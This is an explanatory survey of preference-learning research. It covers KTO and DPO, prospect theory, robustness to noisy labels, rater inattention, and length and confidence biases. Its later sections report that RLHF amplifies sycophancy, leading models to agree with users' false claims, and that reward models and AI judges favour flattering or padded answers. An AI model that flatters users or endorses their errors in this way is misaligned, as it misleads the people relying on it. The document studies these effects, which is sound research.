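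One result did point towards KTO. The PPO version matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B, even though it used fixed rewards of +1 for preferred responses and −1 for the others instead of a learned reward.

### Examples far from the reference point

The slope of the logistic curve determines how much each example affects training. For an example at distance $z = r - z_0$ from the reference point, the gradient of the log-probability has a weight of

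$$\lambda\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,(1-\sigma(\beta z)).$$

With β = 0.1, the product of the σ terms is 0.25 at the reference point and 0.0066 at 50 nats from it, so the distant example gets about one thirty-eighth of the weight. A 200-token response reaches 50 nats if each token becomes 28% more probable.

DPO treats difficult examples very differently. The table shows each example's weight relative to that of an example at distance zero. A negative distance means that the policy currently conflicts with the label. For DPO, the distance is the chosen response's log ratio minus the rejected one's.

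| Distance (nats) | Weight in KTO | Weight in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.03 | 1.99 |
| −10 | 0.79 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +10 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| +50 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

DPO and KTO both give little weight to examples the policy has already learned. DPO gives the most weight to the examples the policy gets most wrong, while KTO nearly ignores them. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps when such examples are mislabelled, but they accept that KTO may also ignore hard examples that are labelled correctly. To counter this, they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. At β = 0.01, an example 50 nats from KTO's reference point still gets 94% of the maximum weight.

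Tversky and Kahneman's experiments did not find this much flattening. On their median curve, doubling the distance from the reference point lowers sensitivity by about 8%. In KTO with β = 0.1, doubling the distance from 50 to 100 nats lowers it by a factor of about 146.

### Contradictory labels

A second theorem concerns prompts on which raters disagree. Suppose only two responses are possible, and 60% of raters prefer A to B. The best DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds by

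$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which is about 58 when β = 0.1. If the reference model favours B by more than about 58 to 1, the best DPO policy therefore still favours B, the minority's choice. From a starting point of 1,000 to 1, it stops at about 17 to 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that each KTO update, by contrast, raises the odds of A, as long as the two weights are equal.

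The theorem compares the point where DPO ends with the direction in which KTO moves. DPO also moves towards A from the starting point, but it has a definite stopping point. Stopping there isn't obviously a mistake, because the KL penalty exists to keep weak evidence from moving the model far from the reference model, and a developer who wants the vote to count for more can lower β. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO's majority rule conflicts with many theories of fairness.

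The equal-weights condition matters. With $\lambda_U = 2.25$ and $\lambda_D = 1$, A's dislikes (40% × 2.25 = 0.9) outweigh its likes (60% × 1 = 0.6). Training then pushes both responses down, and the result depends on the starting policy. If that policy favours B by more than about 3.2 to 1, the first update lowers the odds of A. So KTO protects the majority here only if it leaves out loss aversion.

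### The original results

In the 2024 experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models with between 1.4 and 30 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with the answers in the data set. Without a prior round of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), KTO beat DPO on the three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models. Some of the gap may be due to DPO making the models write much longer responses and invent whole conversations when they had not been fine-tuned first, while KTO kept the length about the same.

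KTO also worked with very unbalanced data. It beat DPO on Llama-7B even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate. On Mistral-7B, KTO still beat DPO when trained on one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%.

In one smaller test, people judged 214 comparisons per method. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the data set's answer 72.9% of the time, and the DPO model's answer 62.1% of the time, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the gap may be larger with human judges because fitting preferences is not the same as maximising the value people get. But with samples of this size, the difference between the two gaps (10.8 and 5.2 points) could be due to chance.

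The most informative results come from changing one part of KTO at a time. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a data set of AI-written ratings, and tested it on BBH and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Loss | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with z0 fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
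| KTO with log σ instead of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line instead of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, undesirable outputs weighted 2 times as heavily | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, undesirable outputs weighted 1.33 times as heavily | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| KTO, desirable outputs weighted 1.33 times as heavily | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| KTO, desirable outputs weighted 2 times as heavily | 43.0 | 45.3 |

These results are the best evidence for the psychological reading, because removing the reference point or changing the curve lowered both scores. But the figures have no error bars, and BBH requires an exact match, so a model loses points for correct answers in the wrong format. The results also varied by benchmark. KTO scored lower than DPO on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test (31.2 against 36.5), and several of the altered weights slightly improved the score on HumanEval, a coding test.

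### Comparisons since then

Later work has not found a consistent advantage for KTO. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. When Llama-3.1-8B learned only from Reddit data, its summaries beat the reference summaries 51% of the time with KTO and 38% with DPO. When the supervised stage also included news articles, the win rates were 55% with KTO and 69% with DPO. Synthetic news data from a larger model raised both to around 80%, but supervised training on those data alone did just as well, so the training data mattered more than the choice of loss.

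In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), the proposed EXPO loss beat KTO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight post-training algorithms on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that their ranking changed with model size. None of 20 variants of DPO significantly beat the original. These results make it less likely that any one loss wins because it captures human psychology, though they don't test that idea directly.

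*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares KTO and DPO using labels that involve no human judgement. A program counts as desirable if it passes its tests and undesirable if it fails. With training data from the same pool of programs, the two losses finished within 1.2 percentage points of each other on all seven scores. KTO evidently works even when there is no human rater whose psychology it could match.

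### Where is the loss aversion?

KTO applies its value function to a log-probability ratio, which raters neither see nor report. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify treating this ratio as the reward by citing DPO's formula, which links the best policy to the reward. Before training reaches that policy, the ratio mainly measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. A response with a thumbs-up can therefore count as a loss early in training and a gain later, even though the rater's opinion of it hasn't changed.

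The weights do not follow prospect theory either. $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. For other cases, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D n_D}{\lambda_U n_U} \le \frac{3}{2},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. After correcting for the imbalance, this range gives desirable outputs equal or greater weight, so it leans towards gains. They explain that most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones, and suggest the opposite setting for tasks such as preventing toxic text.

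Weighting undesirable outputs twice as heavily as desirable ones, the setting closest to human loss aversion, cut the BBH score from 52.6% to 30.5%, below the 46.3% the model scored before preference training. Doubling the weight on desirable outputs also lowered scores, and equal weights gave the best scores on both benchmarks in the table.

Even if KTO's weights were unequal, they would not exactly match loss aversion. In prospect theory, $\lambda$ applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO assigns weights by label, so a desirable response keeps $\lambda_D$ even when its log ratio is below $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the two weighting schemes would coincide once training had put every desirable output above the reference point and every undesirable one below it.

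Researchers often keep KTO's equal weights for good and bad responses. Three studies from 2026 did so: *Decomposing the Delta*, on what models learn from preference pairs; *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*; and *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*. Some descriptions of KTO overlook the equal weights. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, write that its losses for good and bad responses are asymmetric and reflect loss aversion.

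KTO keeps only the reference point and the S-shaped curve from prospect theory. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to an image generator and tried three value functions: one whose slope keeps falling, which they call loss-averse, one whose slope keeps rising, and the S-shaped logistic curve. The logistic curve worked best here too, but they wrote that it was unclear whether prospect theory's assumptions beyond the reference point applied. For text, Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of writing.

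### Explanations without psychology

An S-shaped curve also protects against wrong labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies losses $\ell$ for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is constant. The loss $1 - \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, has this property because the two terms always add up to 1. KTO with equal weights uses this loss on single responses.

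The property makes random errors harmless given enough data. If 20% of labels flip at random, the average loss becomes

$$0.8\,\ell(z) + 0.2\,\ell(-z) = 0.6\,\ell(z) + 0.2,$$

and whatever minimises the right-hand side also minimises the original loss. The usual loss, $-\log\sigma(z)$, lacks this property. If every careful rater would choose A, 20% flipped labels shrink its fitted gap from unlimited to log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

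To test the idea, Nishimori and colleagues kept DPO's comparisons and replaced only its loss. There was no reference point beyond the other response, and no loss aversion. They deliberately flipped some of the labels in two data sets, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and had GPT-4o mini compare its answers with reference answers:

| Data set and loss | Wins, no labels flipped | Wins, 40% flipped |
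|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| Anthropic HH, S-shaped loss | 85.8% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| UltraFeedback, S-shaped loss | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The S-shaped loss helped even with the original labels, which already contain errors, and its advantage grew as the researchers added more errors. This growth is expected if the loss is robust to label errors, but prospect theory gives no particular reason to expect it.

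Robustness also explains why equal weights might work best. If $\lambda_U$ is 2.25 and $\lambda_D$ is 1, the weighted sum of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ is no longer constant, and the protection against wrong labels disappears. A response that deserves a thumbs-up would then lose probability if more than 31% of its labels were wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues list resistance to noise as a reason for KTO's success, so the dispute is mainly over whether the human value function adds anything to that explanation.

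However, Nishimori and colleagues prove that symmetric losses preserve the order of the rewards but do not recover their size. Their proof also assumes that errors are unrelated to the content of the responses. If raters favour long answers, a model trained with the S-shaped loss will learn to favour them too.

A different explanation covers the reference point. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, consider an ordinary classifier that learns to tell thumbs-up responses from thumbs-down ones, using the implicit reward as its score. They prove that its loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same pairs:

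$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Pushing the classifier's loss down therefore also forces the DPO loss down, even if the training data contain no pairs.

The bound is loose when both rewards are far from zero in the same direction. With rewards of 6 and 4, the DPO loss is 0.13 but the classifier's loss is 4.02. Subtracting 5 from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged and cuts the classifier's loss to 0.63. Jung and colleagues tighten the bound this way, by subtracting the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad responses. This midpoint serves as a reference point, though they derive it from algebra, not psychology. KTO's z0 is a different number, but it could also help by centring the rewards.

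With this shift, the classifier matched or beat DPO. On Anthropic's data, KTO improved on the starting model by only about half as much as DPO did. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may have held KTO back. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO's, but they used DPO's rate in most of their experiments and KTO still did well.

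The two papers also report conflicting results about the curve. Replacing σ with log σ turns KTO into this kind of classifier, with z0 as the shift, and in the 2024 ablations that change removed nearly all of KTO's advantage over DPO on GSM8K. Jung and colleagues got good results from log σ with their midpoint shift, but they used different models and tests, so we can't tell whether the choice of shift accounts for the difference.

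Classification theory can also reproduce the whole KTO objective. *PIPA* (2025) proves this when β is 1 and the weights are equal. The classifier treats desirable responses as samples from the policy and undesirable ones as samples from the reference model. Its prior odds that a response is undesirable are $e^{z_0}$ to 1. If $z_0$ is 2, those odds are 7.4 to 1, and a response needs an $r$ of 2 to make them even. KTO then maximises the average probability the classifier gives to the correct label, whereas ordinary logistic regression maximises the average logarithm of that probability. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for small classifiers and calls KTO a prospect-theoretic variant of logistic regression.

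These proofs show that the psychological derivation is unnecessary, but they don't refute it, since a formula can have two correct derivations. The statistical accounts also fit the evidence better, because they explain why KTO works with equal weights and on labels from software tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) already reflects this in its practical advice. It recommends KTO for unpaired, unbalanced or noisy feedback, none of which has to do with how people value losses.

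### Humanline and perceived probability

In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues use the probability weights that KTO leaves out to explain why online training usually gives better models than offline training. Offline methods, such as standard DPO and KTO, train on a fixed set of responses. Online methods, such as GRPO, keep collecting new responses from the policy as it changes. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. Online training takes much more time and computing power than offline training.

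The proposed explanation is that people judge a model by what they think it is likely to produce, so training should draw outputs with the probabilities people perceive. Fresh samples from the model match these perceived probabilities more closely than an old data set does. The match is still imperfect because the samples follow the model's true probabilities, while people overweight extreme outcomes.

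When a gamble has several prizes, prospect theory applies its weighting curve to the chance of winning at least a given amount. Suppose a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 20%, $50 with a probability of 60%, and otherwise loses money. With the median γ of 0.61 for gains, the 20% chance of at least $100 counts as 26%, and the 80% chance of at least $50 counts as 61%. The $100 prize therefore gets a weight of 26%, and the $50 prize gets the difference, 35%. For text, Liu and colleagues again use the log ratio as the outcome, so the extreme outcomes are the tokens whose probabilities have changed most.

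They prove that a trainer can imitate perceived probabilities by dropping some tokens. The rule for dropping tokens compares each token's probability ratio with a random threshold. The threshold is a constant times a draw from a Beta distribution, which ranges between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by γ. If the threshold stops varying, the rule keeps every token whose ratio falls inside a fixed band and ignores the rest. The clipping in PPO and GRPO works the same way, so it is a special case of this rule.

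This special case no longer reflects human data. To match the human curve, the Beta distribution needs a first parameter of γ, between 0 and 1, and a second parameter of 1. It narrows to a single point inside its range only if both parameters grow without limit. The theorem shows that a very flexible rule can turn into clipping, but clipping doesn't reproduce the curve that experimenters measured.

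A "humanline" version of DPO, KTO or GRPO makes two changes to the original method. Every few steps, syncing replaces the reference model with the policy from the previous step. Clipping limits every token's probability ratio, usually to between 0.22 and 4.48, before the loss uses it.

Liu and colleagues tested these versions by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to follow instructions. Online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. With the humanline changes, training on the same offline data matched the online results, and GRPO ran more than six times as fast as its online version. The data still had to be good, since training on the quarter of responses with the lowest probability under the reference model gave significantly worse results.

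Most of the improvement came from syncing, although clipping was needed to close the gap completely. This weakens the case for probability weighting, because syncing doesn't involve γ. Liu and colleagues justify syncing by saying that the standard for judging a model changes as the model improves. A simpler explanation may be that updating the reference model lets the policy move further from its starting point. The random rule, which follows the human curve more closely, also performed no better than plain clipping. Varying γ would be a more direct test. If perception explains the gain, the random rule should work better near 0.61 than at 1, where perceived and true probabilities are equal.

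Humanline also helped with mathematics, where a program checks the answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with new responses sampled 1/64 as often still solved 59.3% of problems on the first attempt, the same as with fully online GRPO. Since the program doesn't distort probabilities as people do, this result is easier to explain as more stable training on old data, though Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the model reasons in language.

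The KTO paper acknowledges that a curve measured on money gambles may not apply to generated text, but says it is intractable to measure the probabilities people assign to so many possible outputs.

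## What does a reward model learn when raters miss differences that matter?

Suppose 400 raters compare two functions for splitting a restaurant bill. Both functions work, and the raters split 200 to 200. Another 400 raters compare two functions for calculating the interest on a loan. One is correct, and the other charges an extra month's interest. Only 5% of the raters notice the error and choose the correct function, while the rest split evenly. On average, the correct function gets 52.5% of the votes, so a 200 to 200 split could easily occur here too by chance.

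The Bradley-Terry loss then trains the reward model to give the two responses in each pair the same reward. This is right for the bill functions, which are close in quality. For the loan functions, the difference is large but raters miss it, so training a policy on these votes does not penalize the error.

### The attention multiplier

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing models hidden differences with an idea that economists call rational inattention. Checking takes effort, so people check only as far as a better choice is worth it to them. The formula resembles the one from the cost-of-thinking argument for Boltzmann rationality, but here the cost of checking can differ from one comparison to the next:

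$$\text{log-odds of } i \text{ over } j = \eta_{ij} + a_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j).$$

The true reward $R_i$ is the value a rater would give response $i$ after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier $a$ is how much of the true difference in reward affects the choice, and it shrinks as checking takes more effort. The default $\eta$ is a bias that doesn't depend on that difference, such as a habit of picking the first response or the longer one. Xing uses the formula as a simplified description of votes and does not claim to derive it for every case.

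If 88% of raters would choose the correct loan function after checking carefully, the true difference is 2 in log-odds. The actual vote of 52.5% has log-odds of 0.1, so with no default, a is 0.1/2 = 0.05.

Votes carry little information when attention is low. With a = 1, a majority of three votes picks out the correct function 96% of the time, but with a = 0.05, reaching even 95% takes about 1,100 votes. Xing proves that the number of votes needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(a^2\Delta^2)$, where Δ is the true difference. This undermines the common rule of thumb that evenly split pairs are the best place to collect more labels. Votes on these pairs carry almost no information about the reward gap if the split is even because nobody noticed the difference, whereas under Bradley-Terry they would carry the most.

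### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

As with the rationality parameter b, problems arise when a varies from one comparison to the next. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. As an illustration, suppose they are solutions to a tax problem. B and C follow the same steps, but C has an error in one line that raters easily spot when the two are side by side. A uses a different and better method, so comparing it with either of the others takes effort.

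| Pair | True difference | a | Log-odds | Actual vote | Vote under the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority picks the better option in every pair, with log-odds of 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for A over C would have to equal the sum of the other two, 2.4, so no set of rewards fits all three votes. If the pairs are equally common, the best fit gives rewards of 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C, which ranks B first even though A is better.

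The order again depends on the total share of wins. A wins 60% of the time against both B and C. B wins 40% of the time against A and 88% against C, averaging 64%. B therefore ranks above A, because its obvious win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A.

With a penalty strength β of 0.1, a policy that started out giving A and B equally often would come to give B about 3.4 times as often as A. The true rewards would have made A about 22,000 times as likely as B. The same voting habits would instead put A first if raters compared A with B more than about 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs.

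### Why more votes cannot separate reward, attention and default

Choices could not separate b from the value gap, and here the default adds a third unknown, because votes reveal only the sum $\eta + a\Delta$. All of these combinations produce a 75% vote, or log-odds of 1.10:

| Default η | Attention multiplier a | True difference Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 1.10 | any value | 0 |
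| 2.10 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the response with 75% of the votes is the worse one. Another million votes would let us estimate the 1.10 more precisely but wouldn't rule out any of the four rows. Xing proves that, for any set of comparisons, we can choose any rewards and attention multipliers and find defaults that make them match the votes exactly. A larger reward model can't help, because the data doesn't contain the missing information.

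If we rule out defaults, we can tell from the majority vote which response in each pair is better, but still not by how much. The votes in the tax example would fit true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 or of 20, 1 and 0, with different attention multipliers.

### A default that fits perfectly

Choices influenced by a default can also pass every test of the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose attention is constant at 1 and raters add a fixed bonus to each response for its length. A short, accurate answer has a true reward of 1 and no bonus, while a padded answer has a true reward of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.8. The padded answer gets 57% of the votes, and the reward model learns a reward of 1 for the short answer and 1.3 for the padded one.

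The bonus can't be detected from the votes, because it depends only on the response and so cancels around any cycle of comparisons, just as a real reward does. Randomising the order of the responses mostly removes any habit of choosing whichever comes first, but it doesn't affect the bonus.

Raters' defaults matter most when their attention is low. Suppose the short answer is better by 1 and raters have a default of 0.4 towards the long one. The long answer gets 35% of the votes when attention is a = 1, but wins with 55% when a = 0.2. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly suggests that tired or careless raters may fall back on "longer is better". This is a conjecture, and measurements of length bias are mixed.

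### Do raters like long answers, or better ones?

Longer answers win more votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a chat service that occasionally asks its users to compare two models' answers. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Answers with richer formatting also won more votes, as did those that took longer to load, perhaps because people saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth. An earlier analysis by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, also found that length was the dominant style factor, with headings, bold text and lists having much smaller effects.

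Neither analysis can separate a preference for length from a preference for what longer answers contain. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to do so by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average across the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with winning the human vote, which suggests a mild dislike. Lists were an exception, and people favoured them about as often as reward models did.

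Much of the raw advantage of long answers probably comes from their content. But for most of the features, participants had to justify each choice in writing, which forces people to read, so the result may understate how much padding sways a rater in a hurry.

### Confident tone

A confident tone is another cue that is easy to notice. Earlier studies collected in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers, and that hedged wording lowers it.

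*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that adding hedges to exactly the AI messages that were wrong reduced people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct messages hardly changed. But this targeting required knowing the right answers. When the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, it hedged 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones, and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

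The participants were working with an AI partner on a task, not labelling preferences, and the main result rests on only 36 hedged messages. If raters react the same way, they will favor an error stated without a hedge over a hedged one, and training will reward the unhedged statement.

### Agreement with the user

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on flattery. The study used an AI model to grade how far responses agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which raters preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

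| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three datasets. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is appropriate, because a response should agree with a user who is right. The worrying result comes from Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly the other way, so the bias depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

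If most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn that agreeing with users is good in itself and also reward agreement with users who are wrong. Checking whether raters agree with one another would not expose this problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the general point that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, in which case their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

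### Does training amplify these biases?

Standard RLHF can turn raters' slight preference into a strong tendency in the policy without any further mistake. Suppose raters prefer agreeing responses 55% of the time, which gives agreement a reward advantage of 0.2. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A policy that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time would then do so 65% of the time. If it had agreed only once in 1,000 answers, the rate would rise to only about 7 in 1,000.

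Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in general, weak optimisation increases agreement if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this comparison depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing response across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, not on how many of those pairs the agreeing response wins. For example, agreeing responses could win 55% of the votes on nine pairs out of ten and still have a lower average reward, if they got only 5% on the tenth.

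They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The responses endorsing the error had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, generating more responses increased agreement with the error on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Optimisation therefore favoured whichever kind of response had the higher average reward, whether it endorsed the error or corrected it.

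Reward models can also exaggerate a bias before any optimisation. In the training data for the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, when only one response used a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. AI models acting as judges preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

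*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the preference data. But the direction of the length bias varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests of reward models on correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct answer 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise. One of them, Skywork-Qwen-8B, scored 85% on concise correct answers and 71% on wordy ones.

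AI judges can add a bias that no human rater supplied. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using grading instructions that stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than it did when trained with instructions that played those values down. They had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

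### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

If attention varies between pairs, log-odds will usually not sum to zero around cycles. Xing looked for this in a Chatbot Arena data set of 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

The test splits the log-odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The cyclic share is 31% in the three-response example and was 4.2% in the Arena votes. Random error alone also produces cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 data sets in which the Bradley-Terry model was exactly true. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of them had a share of 4.2% or more.

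The failure is real in these data but tiny. Using one score per model loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, out of a possible 1 bit. Some of that loss is noise, and a rough correction for it leaves about 0.0013 bits. The result depends partly on the treatment of ties, which were 31% of the votes. Counting each tie as half a win raises the p-value to 0.06, and adding pairs with few votes makes the failure statistically insignificant.

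The test is even weaker evidence that inattention is the cause, because the analysis pools votes across prompts and voters. Pooling can produce cycles even if every voter pays full attention, for instance when one model is better at code and another at poetry.

Bakshi and colleagues object that limited attention should make votes less decisive when two models are hard to tell apart, but votes between versions of the same model are more decisive than the models' scores imply. In the 2025 votes, similar wording predicted decisiveness better than similar meaning did, and answers that differed greatly in length produced less decisive votes.

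This counts against the idea that differences are harder to notice between similar answers. Xing's formula is still consistent with the result because it allows any pattern of attention, including one where similar wording makes the remaining difference easier to notice, as with B and C in the tax example. But the formula would also fit the opposite result, so the Arena votes give it little support. One of the flexible models Bakshi and colleagues tested gives each pair its own multiplier, as Xing's model suggests, and they found it barely better than Bradley-Terry.

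Ties may be a better place to look for missed differences. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of one model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Voters may have missed differences in some of those ties, but the versions may also be equally good.

### What response times reveal

Most RLHF data contain only one vote per pair of responses, which is almost no information about the size of the difference between them. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes using response time as an extra signal. Psychologists have found that people decide faster when their preference is stronger, according to *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025). Their standard explanation, the drift-diffusion model, is that people gather noisy evidence until it favors one option by a large enough margin, which takes less time when the evidence is strong.

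Xing's second study uses an experiment where the true difference is known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The difference in quality ranged from 0 to 3 steps. Answers took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is small but about 350 times as much as the choice carried.

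People also varied in how strongly they responded to the same difference. The multiplier ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so with a one-step difference, one person would choose correctly 61% of the time and another 94%. The multiplier reflects eyesight and effort as well as attention. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step of quality. The direction of cause is unclear, because people may look longer at a bar they are already inclined to choose.

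Judging angles takes about two seconds, but comparing two long answers can take minutes, most of it spent reading. Response times for text will therefore depend heavily on length and reading speed, which could obscure the signal.

A more basic problem is that nothing in the bar task was hidden from raters. Xing argues that response time can help distinguish a close pair from one with a large difference that raters miss, but the experiment had no pairs of the second kind. In the drift-diffusion model, response speed depends on the evidence a person takes in. A rater who misses the error in the loan function takes in no evidence of it, so they may take as long to respond as a rater choosing between the two bill functions.

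## How inconsistent are raters, and do they always have a preference to report?

The raters who missed the error in the loan function would have preferred the correct version if they had checked it. For some other questions, raters may have no preference even after checking. For example, a person asked to score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" out of 100 may have no opinion, but must still enter a number.

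A single label can't reveal whether a preference lies behind it. Repeated labels give some evidence, and researchers use them to measure three things:

- Agreement between raters is how often two people give the same answer about the same responses.
- Self-agreement is how often one person gives the same answer again later.
- Stability is how often one person's answer survives a change that shouldn't matter, such as new wording or a different order.

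One measure of consistency can be high while another is low. Two raters with firm and opposite tastes will always disagree with each other, even though each makes the same choice when shown the same pair again. A rater who always picks the response on the left will also repeat their choices, but will pick the other response if the two are swapped.

### How often do two raters agree?

In several recent data sets, two raters agree on between two thirds and four fifths of comparisons. Agreement was close to 80% for text responses in *TaP* (2025), 78.1% for the responses of AI agents handling private information in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), and 66.9% for generated videos in *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026).

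These percentages depend heavily on which answers raters can give. When people compared AI-generated research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite ideas 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one chose an idea and the other called a tie.

The percentages also depend on how often raters would agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance raters reach. Raters for *PrivacyAlign* agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a response had left something out and 78.1% of the time on preferences, but κ was 0.12 for omissions and 0.61 for preferences. The κ for omissions was low because raters marked only 16.5% of responses as leaving something out, so two people applying that label at random at that rate would already agree 72% of the time.

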